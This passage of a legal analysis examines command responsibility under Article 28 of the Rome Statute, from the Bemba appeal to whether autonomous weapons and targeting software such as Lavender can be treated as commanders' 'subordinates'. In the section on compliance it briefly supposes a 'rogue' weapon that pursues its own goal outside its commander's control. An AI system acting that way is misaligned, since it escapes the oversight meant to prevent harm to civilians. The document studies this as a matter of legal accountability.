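Courts therefore consider material ability twice, first to decide whether the commander had effective control, and then to decide what the commander could be expected to have done with it. The majority accepted that the obstacles had not completely prevented Bemba from investigating. It also accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that he had ultimate disciplinary authority, but held that such authority can have limits that a court must take into account. A commander can thus have enough power to meet the control requirement and still be acquitted because the measures in question were not feasible.

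Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* objects to this part of the judgment, arguing that the trial judges had considered Bemba's location at several points and that the majority did not clearly justify its conclusion. The first objection is correct, since the trial judgment describes him as remote from the operations and then sets out how he kept in touch with them. But the majority did not make distance a defence. One of its members wrote in *Concurring Separate Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji* that remoteness is not "a controlling factor of innocence", though it can complicate the question of guilt. The majority's reasoning is more open to criticism on the facts. The main practical difficulty it described was investigating in an unfamiliar country, which Bemba's movement had at least partly overcome by including local people in the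 inquiry.

### What the appeal left open

The appeal settled that a court must base the measures it expects of a commander on the commander's actual powers, and that the prosecution must give notice of what it alleges the commander failed to do. The Appeals Chamber can depart from its earlier rulings, but its own case law requires convincing reasons. It gave no majority ruling on whether Bemba had effective control or on how to assess control over troops lent to another state. *New Court, Same Division* criticizes the judgment for reflecting the long-standing disagreement about command responsibility instead of clarifying the doctrine.

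In the *Public Redacted Version of Appellant's document in support of the appeal* (2016), Bemba's lawyers argued that the trial judges had confused effective control with overall command. They said Bemba had committed his troops to a multinational force under the Central African authorities' operational control and kept only "residual aspects of command". A defence expert, General Seara, had testified that one commander cannot take responsibility for strategy, operations and tactics at once, and that two forces cannot fight side by side under independent chains of command. Troops lent to another state keep some "organic link" with the state that sent them, which the defence said a court could mistake for control. The lawyers added that the traditional factors might not suit command across borders. The majority noted the argument but did not decide it.

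In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*, the two judges agreed that overall command alone does not make anyone criminally responsible, but found that the trial judges had applied the right test, material ability. The trial judges had rejected the general's evidence as unreliable. The dissenters thought that even if it were reliable, it would be only "tangentially relevant", because effective control depends on what Bemba could do in the circumstances.

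The dissenters also defended the traditional factors. Bemba's lawyers had relied on the AFRC judgment, but the judges in that case wrote that those factors "remain central" even for irregular forces. The same court applied them across a border when it considered whether Charles Taylor, then president of Liberia, had effective control over armed groups in Sierra Leone. The dissenters treated distance and an unusual command structure as facts to weigh within the ordinary test. They saw no error in the finding that the Central African army's disorganisation and its poor relations with Bemba's troops made a transfer of command less likely.

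The dissenters' answer on the law is persuasive, because a test of practical ability does not depend on what armies call their levels of command. A defendant can still dispute the facts. If Central African officers had been disciplining Bemba's soldiers, and the soldiers had ignored messages from Gbadolite, the lawyers' description of his command as residual would have been a good defence. The dissenters wrote that the majority would not necessarily disagree with them on the points it left undecided, but they were two of the five judges.

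Two judges in the majority, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, took a narrower view of control. In a joint separate opinion published by the ICC (2018), they called it "simply impossible" for senior commanders to control hundreds or thousands of soldiers effectively. They wrote that this is the job of the platoon or section commander, and that commanders can answer only for crimes by people they command directly and can actually monitor.

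Taken literally, this would change the test considerably. The trial judges had held that it makes no difference whether other officers stand between the commander and the perpetrators. In the Karadžić case, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal had likewise treated the remoteness of a superior's control as a question of evidence. The two ICC judges supported their view with the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, which refers to a direct link between superior and subordinate. But the passage they quote in their footnote goes on to warn that the rule is not limited to the commander who gives the perpetrator direct orders.

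Their opinion also contains a more moderate version of the argument. They accept that a court can convict a senior commander for a crime at the bottom of the chain, but say that, strictly speaking, the court blames the commander for failing to monitor the officers in between. Under this version, a general may still have effective control over a distant platoon, but the prosecutor would have to prove it through the general's power over the platoon's commander, including the power to strengthen that officer's authority or replace the officer.

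## The view that an autonomous weapon can be treated as a subordinate

The commanders in these cases had power over people. If no human subordinate has committed a crime, a prosecutor can use Article 28 only by showing that the weapon itself was a subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous weapon can be a subordinate.

The article deals only with autonomous cyber weapons, which are programs that attack computer networks. But the core of its argument doesn't depend on the weapon being software, because a drone unit also has commanders, crews, procedures and communications.

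### The argument from command and control

Buchan and Tsagourias accept that command responsibility grew out of relationships between people, and that it applies in the ordinary way when soldiers use an autonomous weapon to commit a crime.

1. Commanders already answer for subordinates who make their own decisions. An officer orders a platoon to clear a street, and the soldiers decide when to fire and at whom. They are still the officer's subordinates.
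2. Soldiers are subordinates because they have a place in an organised system of command and control. Through this system a commander plans operations, gives instructions, follows events and corrects mistakes. It also limits what subordinates can decide for themselves.
3. An autonomous weapon has a place in the same system. A commander gives it a task and limits, and may be able to monitor it, change the task or end it. The weapon may choose how to carry out the task, or even learn as it goes, but it does so within a framework that people have set.
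4. Only the means of control differ. Commanders control soldiers through personal, physical and institutional means, and weapons through technical ones. The relationship with the weapon still "resembles and replicates" the relationship with a soldier.

The first step is uncontroversial, and British military doctrine gives some support to the comparison with a subordinate. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence, quoted by Buchan and Tsagourias, described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It expected the overall activity of such an aircraft to be predictable even if its individual actions were not, and an officer might describe a good platoon in much the same way. Even Human Rights Watch (2015), which campaigns against these weapons, accepted that their autonomy makes them "legally analogous to human soldiers in some ways", although it expected commanders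 to escape liability in most cases.

The second step is weaker, because a supply truck also has a place in the system but is not a subordinate. The argument works better if a subordinate must also receive orders that leave some choices open, and then make those choices. Buchan and Tsagourias seem to have this in mind when they call the weapons "agents". Under this requirement, a landmine would not be a subordinate, even though it meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

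The view is also difficult to apply to highly autonomous weapons. A weapon needs considerable discretion to resemble a soldier, but more discretion may make it harder to control. Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that the law faces "serious challenges" as autonomy increases. Their view therefore best fits weapons that make real choices which a commander can still follow and correct.

### General and case-by-case control

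Buchan and Tsagourias divide command and control into two levels. The "macro" level consists of the general measures that keep subordinates under command and within the law, such as training, testing and a working reporting system. The "micro" level is the use of those measures in a particular case, for example to order a drone away from a street. In support, they cite the Halilović case, in which trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal described a general and a specific duty to prevent crimes.

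Case-by-case control depends on general control. A commander can't redirect the drone if it has no reliable radio link or nobody has trained the crew to use one. Buchan and Tsagourias therefore want courts to look at both levels together.

The distinction helps their case because it makes the general's position less unusual. Generals do not direct each shot a soldier fires, yet nobody concludes that they lack control over the army. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, likewise bases commanders' responsibility on their broader control of operations, since they do not directly control each engagement.

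But a well-organised unit doesn't excuse a commander who then stops paying attention. Buchan and Tsagourias write that the duty to control a weapon continues after its launch, even if its programming was appropriate. They expect the commander to do a great deal beforehand as well:

- make sure that others have tested the weapon and protected it from tampering
- limit where and for how long it can operate
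- have it programmed, where possible, to recognise protected targets
- understand it well enough to be confident that it will comply with the law of war, and to intervene if it does not.

The commander does not have to inspect every line of code. But suppose new software would help the weapon distinguish civilian networks from military ones, and the commander never installs it. If the weapon then attacks a civilian network, a court could find that the commander should have known the old version made such an attack more likely. If a cyber weapon is about to commit a crime inside a closed network where its own side cannot reach it, Buchan and Tsagourias think the commander may have to warn the enemy that the weapon is there.

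### The Bemba factors applied to a machine

Buchan and Tsagourias write that "most" of the ten factors from the Bemba trial judgment apply to autonomous cyber weapons, but they do not go through them one by one. The table applies each factor to a drone.

| Factor | Does it fit? | What it would mean for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Official position and actual tasks | Carries over | The officer's appointment and daily work with the drone |
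| 2. Power to issue orders | Carries over | Setting its mission, area and kinds of target |
| 3. Capacity to reassign units | Carries over | Moving it to another unit or task |
| 4. Capacity to ensure compliance | Needs translation | Testing it, monitoring it and comparing its records with its instructions |
| 5. Power to promote, replace, remove, discipline or investigate | Partly | Replacement and removal carry over; discipline becomes repair or reprogramming, and investigation a technical inquiry; promotion does not fit |
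| 6. Authority to deploy and withdraw | Carries over | Launching and recalling it |
| 7. Control over the means of war | Needs translation | Controlling its ammunition, power supply and data links |
| 8. Control over finances | Does not fit | A drone does not depend on wages |
| 9. Representing the forces in negotiations | Does not fit | A drone has no position for a leader to represent |
| 10. Representing the movement's ideology | Does not fit | A drone has no beliefs |

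Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, calls the factors "largely anthropocentric". This is fair, but it doesn't defeat the analogy, because the factors are only evidence. The trial judges had already adapted the list for irregular forces, and a court could adapt it again for machines. The factors that drop out mostly concern people's reasons for following a leader, which a machine doesn't need.

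The seventh factor fits the analogy less well. It lists control of weapons among the things that may show that a commander controls the forces. The judges evidently thought of weapons as separate from the forces that use them, and a court that accepted the drone as a subordinate would have to treat it as both a weapon and a member of the forces.

#### Compliance

Disobedience is evidence against control, but Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a weapon that departs from its instructions is usually not disobeying them. It is carrying out the order but has processed the information differently. A drone that mistakes a school for an enemy compound would thus remain under its general's command, as would a soldier who made the same mistake. They make an exception for a "rogue" weapon that pursues its own goal outside the commander's framework. The commander does not have effective control over such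 a weapon, so command responsibility cannot apply.

The comparison with a mistaken soldier is reasonable, but it makes the fourth factor much less informative. If almost every departure from instructions counts as a way of following them, a court can rarely use non-compliance as evidence against control. Buchan and Tsagourias partly allow for this by accepting that a court may still doubt how effective the control was. The machine equivalent of obedience is how reliably the weapon keeps to its limits and responds to a command to stop.

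#### Discipline and replacement

Because a commander can't court-martial an autonomous weapon, Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the word "repress" in Article 28, which the Bemba trial judges defined with verbs including "restrain" and "keep or hold back". A commander can restrain a machine by correcting the defect, sending it back to the programmers or taking it out of service. They would also put this duty on a new commander if the weapon committed the crime under a predecessor. That goes further than the case law, which requires the commander to have had control when the crime happened.

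Critics object that repairing a machine is not punishing it. A defender of the analogy can reply that effective control means the ability to prevent *or* punish. If the power to punish can be enough without the power to prevent, as in the Perišić case, a commander who can stop a machine but cannot punish it should also count as having effective control. The Perišić judges did not consider this reverse case, but the word "or" supports the argument.

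Buchan and Tsagourias borrow from case law on leaders who commit crimes through an organisation. In the Katanga case, the ICC's pre-trial judges treated the interchangeability of subordinates as a sign of the leader's power, because if one person refuses an order, somebody else will carry it out. This reasoning may fit machines even better than people, since one drone can replace another of the same model within minutes. But the case law concerns direct responsibility under Article 25, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

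### "Digital subordinates" and the war in Gaza

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) apply a similar idea to decision-support systems, which recommend targets to people. Their main examples are Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza.

Gospel analyses surveillance data, including images and communications, to find structures it links to militants. Lavender scores individual Palestinians from 1 to 100 on their similarity to known Hamas operatives, based on data such as shared WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of phone or address. Anyone above a threshold becomes a potential target, and the military has moved the threshold over time.

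According to reports in +972 Magazine and Local Call, Lavender at first flagged as many as 37,000 men. Scharf and Bazzy put its error rate at up to 10 percent and say that analysts often spent only 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was male. These details come from press accounts, and much about the systems remains classified. Scharf and Bazzy also attribute roughly 25,000 deaths to strikes on targets the military's AI systems identified, but the note to that figure gives a number of targets and no basis for the number of deaths.

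Scharf and Bazzy conclude that human approval had become almost a formality. They propose that courts treat such software as a "digital subordinate", because it helps shape decisions within the chain of command. Commanders would then have versions of the three duties they have towards soldiers.

To train an autonomous weapon, commanders would have to ensure that its software's design reflects the law of war. This includes testing the software under controlled conditions and updating it to correct errors and biases.

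Commanders would have to monitor the software as it works and be able to intervene by overriding or halting it. Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that this can be difficult because of the software's speed and because users cannot see how it reaches its results (the "black box" problem). Commanders would also have to question its recommendations instead of simply accepting them.

After a violation, investigators would use the system's records to reconstruct what happened. Any punishment would fall on people because, according to Scharf and Bazzy, these systems "are not sentient and are not making decisions autonomously". Those responsible might include commanders, operators, developers and procurement officers.

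This solves the problem of punishing a machine but weakens the analogy, because the software is then a subordinate for two of the three duties and a tool for the third. A commander who disciplines an analyst for careless checking shows control over the analyst but not over Lavender.

The proposal may also be unnecessary in some of the cases that prompted it. Scharf and Bazzy describe a strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander whom the Israeli military located with an experimental AI tool for analysing audio. Officers approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. If the strike was unlawful because the expected civilian harm was excessive, a prosecutor could charge the officers who approved it, and their superiors under Article 28, without treating the software as anyone's subordinate.

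Lavender is a harder case because an analyst who approves a wrong name may honestly believe that the person is a fighter, and so may have committed no war crime. Treating the software as a subordinate would help the prosecutor, since there may be no guilty human subordinate. But Lavender only produced a recommendation and did not attack anybody, so it is difficult to say what crime the software itself committed. Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal may suit this case better. They would treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convict as accessories the people who knowingly contributed to its use. That form of liability doesn't require effective control.

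### From recommending targets to attacking them

The idea of a digital subordinate is in some respects stronger for an autonomous weapon than for Lavender. A weapon that selects a building and fires at it has carried out the attack, so the question of how a recommendation could amount to a crime does not arise. The weapon also does more of what a soldier does. If the duty to train and test applies to software that draws up a list of targets, it should apply at least as strictly to a weapon that carries out attacks.

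The duty to intervene is harder to transfer from decision-support systems to autonomous weapons. With a decision-support system, the military can prevent a wrongful strike by withholding approval, which every strike requires. An autonomous weapon needs no approval, so a supervisor must notice the mistake and stop the weapon before it fires. The same legal duty therefore requires different powers, so Lavender's 20-second checks are poor evidence of whether commanders have the powers they need over a drone.

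Discipline is the biggest problem for treating an autonomous weapon as a subordinate. Scharf and Bazzy direct discipline at people because decision-support systems do not decide autonomously, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own targets. Elsewhere they write that commanders should answer for digital subordinates even when these have "a high degree of autonomy", which is hard to reconcile with that reasoning.

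They could instead rely on their claim that AI has no capacity for agency or intent, which would justify punishing only people whether a system recommends targets or attacks them. But that claim weakens the comparison with a soldier, who has both. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone deserves punishment. After a Lavender strike, investigators can at least question the analyst who approved the name, but after a strike by an autonomous weapon, they might find that the designers, the testers and the operator had all acted reasonably.

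Buchan and Tsagourias give the better account of discipline for weapons that attack by themselves. They count repairing or withdrawing the weapon as a way of repressing its crimes, so they do not need to find a guilty person below the commander. Scharf and Bazzy's account is more useful before the attack, where their duties of testing and supervision apply to both kinds of system.

### Earlier proposals

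The idea of applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons is older than either article. Jain (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, described the actions of such a weapon as partly those of a weapon and partly those of a combatant. Several people might share responsibility for those actions through overlapping chains of criminal and civil liability.

Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, explains that Jain's answer depends on the kind of autonomy. A machine with "strong" autonomy would act for its own reasons, in light of its experience. Command responsibility could apply to it fairly easily, since its commander might anticipate what it would do. The behaviour of a machine with "emergent" autonomy depends on unpredictable sensor data and probabilistic reasoning, so a case about it would depend on whether its commander had been reckless or negligent about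 the risk.

Present-day weapons are much closer to the emergent kind, so the doctrine best fits a machine that armies do not yet have. Danaher also points out that a reasonable commander always foresees some risk in using a lethal autonomous weapon. If foreseeing some risk were enough to make a commander negligent, commanders might avoid the technology altogether, a result that only opponents of these weapons would welcome.

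Peter Margulies, an American law professor, proposed a standard of "dynamic diligence" in a 2017 book chapter. Commanders would have to keep reassessing an autonomous weapon and adjusting its limits while it was in service. *Legal and Policy Implications of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Soni and Dominic, 2020) later presented the standard as a possible way forward.

### Existing law or a proposal to change it

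Spadaro, who rejects the analogy, writes that Buchan and Tsagourias reinterpret the existing doctrine, while Margulies and Jain propose a new version of it.

Buchan and Tsagourias present their argument as an interpretation of existing law. They conclude that command responsibility can apply to autonomous cyber weapons "with the necessary adjustments and interpretative refinement". These adjustments are large. One is to accept that a machine can commit the underlying crime by carrying out the forbidden act, even without a guilty mind. They also prefer to see command responsibility as punishment for the commander's own neglect of duty, which makes the subordinate's guilt less important.

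Trial judges in the Halilović case supported that view of command responsibility under the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute. But Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that Article 28 is worded differently and makes commanders responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes. Spadaro cites a leading commentary on the Rome Statute which finds that most scholars and judges read Article 28 that way. Buchan and Tsagourias cite no case in which a court treated a machine as a subordinate. Their article is best understood as an argument about how judges should read Article 28.

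Scharf and Bazzy are more open about wanting change. They ask for "judicial adaptation" of command responsibility and do not claim that courts already recognise digital subordinates. They prefer this to a new treaty because governments are reluctant to accept binding rules and negotiations could weaken the Geneva Conventions.

Oimann and Salatino (2024), in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, give this general approach some support. They find that the theoretical foundation of command responsibility "appears robust" and that the significant practical concerns about it do not rule out its use for military AI. But judges do not gain the power to extend a criminal rule just because there is a sound reason to do so. The pre-trial judges in Bemba required a strict reading of Article 28(a), which leaves little room for the flexibility Scharf and Bazzy want. The treaty's member states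 could remove the doubt by amending Article 28, but Scharf and Bazzy chose their approach partly to avoid an amendment.

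## The view that a weapon cannot be a subordinate

Spadaro doubts that changing Article 28 to cover machines is either necessary or useful. On this view an autonomous weapon is still a weapon, however autonomous it is, and cannot commit a crime or be anyone's subordinate. Only the people who build, launch and supervise it can be subordinates, and a commander can be responsible for their crimes.

Spadaro gives three reasons for the view that a weapon cannot be a subordinate: a commander's control over a machine is the wrong kind of control, a commander cannot punish a machine or send it for trial, and a machine cannot commit a crime. Any one of these would be enough to keep the weapon outside Article 28, so Buchan and Tsagourias must answer all three.

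### Control over people and control over tools

Most of the law's wording suggests that a subordinate is a person. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I refers to "other persons", and the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals refer to crimes by "a subordinate". The word "forces" in Article 28(a) is less clear. Spadaro follows a commentary by Roberta Arnold and Miles Jackson, who take it to mean the organised armed forces, groups and units that fight under a responsible command. Guénaël Mettraux, who wrote a book on the doctrine, calls the relationship between superior and subordinate "inter-personal in nature".

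Buchan and Tsagourias rely on what a commander can do with the weapon, such as limiting where it operates, changing its task or withdrawing it. Spadaro replies that armies do these things with every weapon they own. A colonel can move a howitzer, restrict it to certain targets and hours, and send it to the rear, but nobody considers it the colonel's subordinate.

Making choices within orders is not enough to make something a subordinate, though a defender of the analogy can point out that an autonomous weapon, unlike a howitzer, selects its own targets. A patrol dog learns commands, usually obeys them, decides for itself whom to chase and comes back when called. If the dog mauled a prisoner, a prosecutor would ask what the handler had done, but it would be odd to charge the handler with failing to prevent the dog's crime.

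Sassòli (2014), whom Spadaro quotes, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that people and weapon systems differ in kind rather than in degree, because only a human combatant is "an addressee of legal obligations". A soldier ordered to kill a prisoner has a duty to refuse, and command responsibility requires commanders to make sure that people with such duties carry them out. A drone, like a dog, has no duties. If it spares a prisoner, it does so because somebody designed it or set it to.

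Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that a commander cannot delegate any authority to an autonomous weapon because it is not a responsible agent. In an army, the authority to use force passes down from the commander-in-chief to the private, and at every level a human being takes on both the authority and the responsibility. A commander who delegates a decision must still oversee the person who receives it. A sergeant who is allowed to decide whether to fire on a house takes on that decision and the blame for a bad one, but a general who sends out an autonomous drone has kept the decision and made it in advance, in general terms.

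Asaro's argument identifies the general as the person with a duty under the law of war to take precautions when planning an attack, but it does not make the general easier to convict. If the decision never leaves the general, the natural charge is direct responsibility under Article 25, which requires intent. As Spadaro points out, international law does not make a breach of the duty to take precautions a crime in itself, although the general's state may be responsible for it.

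Spadaro accepts that a weapon can work without human intervention and still be under human control before, during and after its use, through its design, its testing and the limits its users set. But Spadaro argues that this is control over a tool, while effective control in Article 28 is control over individuals. On this view, a general could have constant video from a drone and a reliable way to stop it, and still not have the relationship that Article 28 requires.

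The difference also affects training. Instructors can teach soldiers general rules because soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, and the threat of punishment may deter those who ignore the lesson. A commander can have a weapon's software tested and corrected, and this may make the weapon more reliable than a badly trained soldier, but the weapon has no conscience and punishment cannot deter it.

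Coco agrees that control over a weapon or an algorithm is qualitatively different from control over people. People who work with autonomous weapons may not make that distinction. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence tended to attribute more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. This perception may affect how closely they supervise the weapon, but it doesn't change the weapon's legal status.

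Scharf and Bazzy take nearly the opposite position. They treat software as a "digital subordinate" and would allow courts to count developers, procurement officers and operators as its commanders. Spadaro considers it inaccurate to call people superiors because they develop, program or operate a weapon. The case law supports Spadaro, since it requires a hierarchy between the superior and the perpetrator, and an official who bought the software may have nobody to give orders to.

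The argument about control is convincing as a statement of existing law. The courts were dealing only with human subordinates, but Sassòli's reason does not depend on their decisions. A commander cannot be in charge of making a weapon fulfil its legal duties unless a weapon can have such duties.

### Repressing a machine's crimes

The trial judges in Bemba's case read Article 28 as imposing three separate duties on commanders: to prevent crimes, to repress them, and to submit the matter to the authorities. Spadaro argues that a commander could never perform the second or third duty for a machine, because no officer has disciplinary power over it and no court can try it. Effective control means the material ability to carry out a superior's duties. Spadaro concludes that a commander who can never carry out two of them does not have the relationship with the weapon that the doctrine requires.

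Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the duty to repress, which for them includes repairing or withdrawing a weapon, begins while a crime is still going on. Suppose a drone fires on a column of refugees, and its commander orders it to land as it turns for a second pass. The commander has restrained the attack, which meets the trial judges' definition of repression. Spadaro's claim that a commander could never repress a machine's crimes is therefore too strong.

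The reply is less convincing once the attack is over. Many attack drones explode on their targets, which leaves nothing to repair or withdraw. The commander can ground the other drones of the same model, but that mainly prevents the next attack.

Spadaro also denies that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon serves any of the usual aims of punishment, which are retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation. This seems wrong about incapacitation, since a grounded drone cannot attack anyone. Spadaro accepts that a court can incapacitate a company by suspending its licence. Unlike grounding a drone, which does not deter other drones, a suspension also hurts the company's managers and so gives them a reason to behave better.

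A commander can refer the matter to the authorities, but only in a limited way. Article 28 requires the commander to submit "the matter", and a commander can report a strike to military investigators without knowing who was at fault. The investigators can then examine what the operator, the programmers and the commander did, but if they conclude that none of them committed an offence, they have nobody to prosecute.

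Even if Spadaro were right that a commander can't repress or refer a machine's crimes, the ability to prevent them might be enough, because the Yugoslavia tribunal's test was the ability to prevent *or* punish. The ICC's trial judges named three duties but kept the "or" in their definition of control. The duties determine what a commander must do with that control, and they don't require the prosecutor to prove all three abilities. Coco likewise treats preventing and punishing as separate duties, so that failure in either can make a superior liable.

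Effective control does not require that the subordinate can be punished afterwards. If a soldier tells his captain that he is going to blow himself up in a crowded market, and the captain lets him go, nobody can punish the soldier after the attack. But the captain could have stopped him, and it would be strange to conclude from the soldier's death that the captain never had effective control.

Spadaro could answer that the soldier was the kind of being a captain can punish, and a machine is not. That is true, but it returns to the argument that a machine is not a person. Buchan and Tsagourias make their position harder to defend by calling the duties a continuum "rather than alternatives". If the duties belong together, a commander who can only prevent violations can do just part of what the law expects. But they add that what a commander must do depends on the control he or she actually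 has.

The power to prevent can therefore be enough control under the wording of the test. But the Bizimungu judgment separately requires a subordinate, and the power to prevent doesn't make the weapon one.

### The underlying crime and its mental element

A crime normally has a physical element, the forbidden act (*actus reus*), and a mental element (*mens rea*). According to Mettraux, the subordinate must have committed an offence with all its elements, or an international court has no jurisdiction. Spadaro agrees. The subordinate need not have fired the shot, since ordering or assisting the crime also counts, but somebody under the commander must have had the required state of mind.

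Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways around this. One is to say that a weapon can have the mental element. On this view, it is "aware" of a fact when its sensors recognise it, and it can be certain of a consequence because its programmers coded that consequence in advance. Spadaro objects that intent implies blame, which only people can deserve. The theory also fails in the kind of case for which prosecutors would need it. The drone that hit the school had classified it as an enemy compound, so if its classifications are its knowledge, it "knew" it was attacking a lawful target and had no criminal intent.

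Their preferred answer is that the physical act is sufficient. It draws on a distinction that some legal systems make between two kinds of defence:

- A justification makes the act lawful. A soldier who kills an attacker in self-defence has done nothing wrong.
- An excuse leaves the act unlawful but means that the person is not to blame, for example because of a serious mental disorder.

Chantal Meloni thinks that a subordinate's justification also protects the superior, because there was no crime to prevent. If the subordinate has only an excuse, she thinks the superior should still have prevented the act or referred it to the authorities, who decide whether the excuse is valid. The superior is free only of the duty to punish, since the subordinate does not deserve punishment. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that command responsibility requires a wrongful act but not a guilty perpetrator. An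 autonomous weapon can carry out a wrongful act by attacking civilians, so they think its commander can be responsible.

Spadaro answers that excuses arise in exceptional circumstances, whereas a machine never has intent. A rule that allows for the occasional blameless subordinate still assumes that subordinates can usually be blamed. This is a fair point about how the doctrine works, but it doesn't quite refute the inference. Buchan and Tsagourias might ask why a court that can do without the subordinate's blame in one case could not do without it in every case.

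A better answer is that a person who has an excuse usually still intended the act. A soldier who shoots a prisoner during a psychotic episode may intend to kill him but escape conviction because of the illness. Meloni's rule therefore shows that a superior can be responsible when the subordinate is not to blame, but not that a superior can be responsible when nobody intended the crime.

The closer human comparison for the school case is a gunner who shells a school, honestly believing it is a barracks. The gunner has not committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians, so there is no such crime for a superior to be responsible for. If the physical act were enough, a general could be convicted under Article 28 after a gunner's honest mistake if the general should have foreseen it and did too little. That might be a good rule, but it would change the law for human soldiers as well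 as machines.

The physical act is also hard to identify without considering someone's state of mind. The law of war allows armies to attack military targets even if they expect some civilian deaths, so long as these are not excessive. Whether a civilian was the object of the attack or an incidental victim depends largely on what the attacker was aiming at. When a drone carries out the attack, a court can answer this only by determining what some person wanted it to hit, or by treating the drone's classification of the target as an aim.

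Buchan and Tsagourias also argue that a commander does not need to know the perpetrators' identities, must step in before a crime is complete, and can be responsible for subordinates' unfinished crimes, such as attempts. None of this removes the need for intent. If a patrol leaves behind prisoners with bound hands and bullet wounds, a court can infer murder without knowing which soldier committed it. A commander can also have a duty to act on early signs of a crime even if nobody can be convicted unless the crime, or an attempt at it, follows.

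Their main argument is that command responsibility punishes the commander for neglect of duty. But even the Halilović trial judges, whom they quote in support, wrote that the commander bears responsibility "because of the crimes committed by his subordinates". The judges were explaining what the commander is guilty of, and assumed that subordinates had committed crimes. Coco thinks a separate offence of neglect of duty could one day cover AI systems too, but only after significant legal development.

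Spadaro opposes such a change, arguing that it would create a standard of criminal negligence under which whoever was supposedly in control would always be liable, contrary to the principle of no punishment without fault. This is an exaggeration, because a prosecutor would still have to show that the commander should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable measures. But the objection has force for weapons whose behaviour nobody can foresee. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor whom Spadaro quotes, considers it unjust to convict commanders for actions they can "neither predict nor punish".

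Recent writing mostly supports Spadaro on the mental element. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 paper on military cyber operations, also assumes that the system cannot form criminal intent. It adds that a commander may authorise an operation long before the system acts, and can then deny knowing what the system would do. The paper concludes that command responsibility makes the lack of accountability worse. That conclusion relies partly on the Yugoslavia tribunal's refusal to convict commanders for negligence. This refusal matters less at the ICC, where a commander can be guilty because he or she "should have known".

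In a Justice in Conflict post, the legal scholar Masoud Zamani agrees with Spadaro that it is difficult to identify a superior and a subordinate, but describes proposals that would supply the missing intent. Gabriel Hallevy has suggested that code can contain "algorithmic mens rea", a pattern of behaviour that resembles human intent, such as systematically targeting protected people. Courts could then treat AI systems somewhat like corporations. The ICC could not do this today because it has jurisdiction only over natural persons. The proposal would also do little in the school case, where the weapon made a mistake and showed no such pattern.

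### When the operator intends the attack

In Spadaro's view, superiors remain responsible for the crimes of human operators, programmers and junior commanders. Suppose a sergeant wants to drive farmers out of a village. The sergeant sets a drone's target profile to match their tractors and draws its search area around their fields. The drone finds a tractor and kills the driver. The sergeant did not choose which civilian would die but meant one to, and is therefore guilty of intentionally attacking civilians.

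The sergeant's captain saw the mission settings that morning, understood them and said nothing. The captain had effective control over the sergeant, knew what was about to happen and could have cancelled the mission before launch, so the fact that nobody could recall the drone afterwards is irrelevant. A court can convict the captain under Article 28 without deciding whether the drone was a subordinate.

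The colonel above them learns of the attack a week later and does nothing beyond filing the report. By then the colonel could not prevent the killing but could have had the sergeant investigated, and failing to do so is a separate ground of responsibility. Judges who read a causal requirement into Article 28 would also want evidence that the colonel's poor supervision before the attack contributed to the crime.

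If a programmer had secretly added tractors to the drone's list of military vehicles, the programmer's superior could be responsible in the same way. Spadaro warns that this is harder to prove. The prosecutor must link the code to the armed conflict and to the killing. The prosecutor must also show that the law of war already applied, which may be doubtful if the programmer wrote the code in peacetime. A manager at a private company would normally be a civilian superior under Article 28(b), so proving that the manager should have known would not be enough.

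### When nobody intends the attack

A strike in July 2026 comes close to the second kind of case. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone with experimental AI that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they chose a type of target but did not choose whom the drone would kill. The drone had no link to its operators in flight and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

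Whether anyone under the Russian commander committed a crime depends first on what the tanks were used for. If they were civilian property with no military use, and the operators knew it, the operators intended an unlawful attack. Their superiors could then be responsible for that crime, even though nobody planned the three deaths. If the tanks supplied military vehicles, they may have been a lawful target. A prosecutor would then have to show that the operators meant to hit civilians or knew that the attack would cause clearly excessive civilian harm, and the fact that a drone hit a building on its way to the target is poor evidence of either.

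On Spadaro's view, no subordinate has then committed a crime, so Article 28 does not apply, even if a general knew that the software was experimental. Spadaro would not simply blame the operators either. Blame presupposes that a person could have avoided doing wrong, and operators who cannot intervene or cannot understand how the weapon reaches its decisions may not have been able to.

Treating the drone as a subordinate might not produce a conviction either. Without a link to the drone, the commander might not have effective control over it, and a prosecutor would have to rely on the limits people set before launch.

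Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a system kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the broader idea that targeting mistakes will always leave a gap in accountability. Spadaro argues that a first malfunction puts both the operator and the superior on notice. If they keep using the weapon, the superior can be responsible for failing to prevent later war crimes, and may have to suspend its use until programmers have corrected it.

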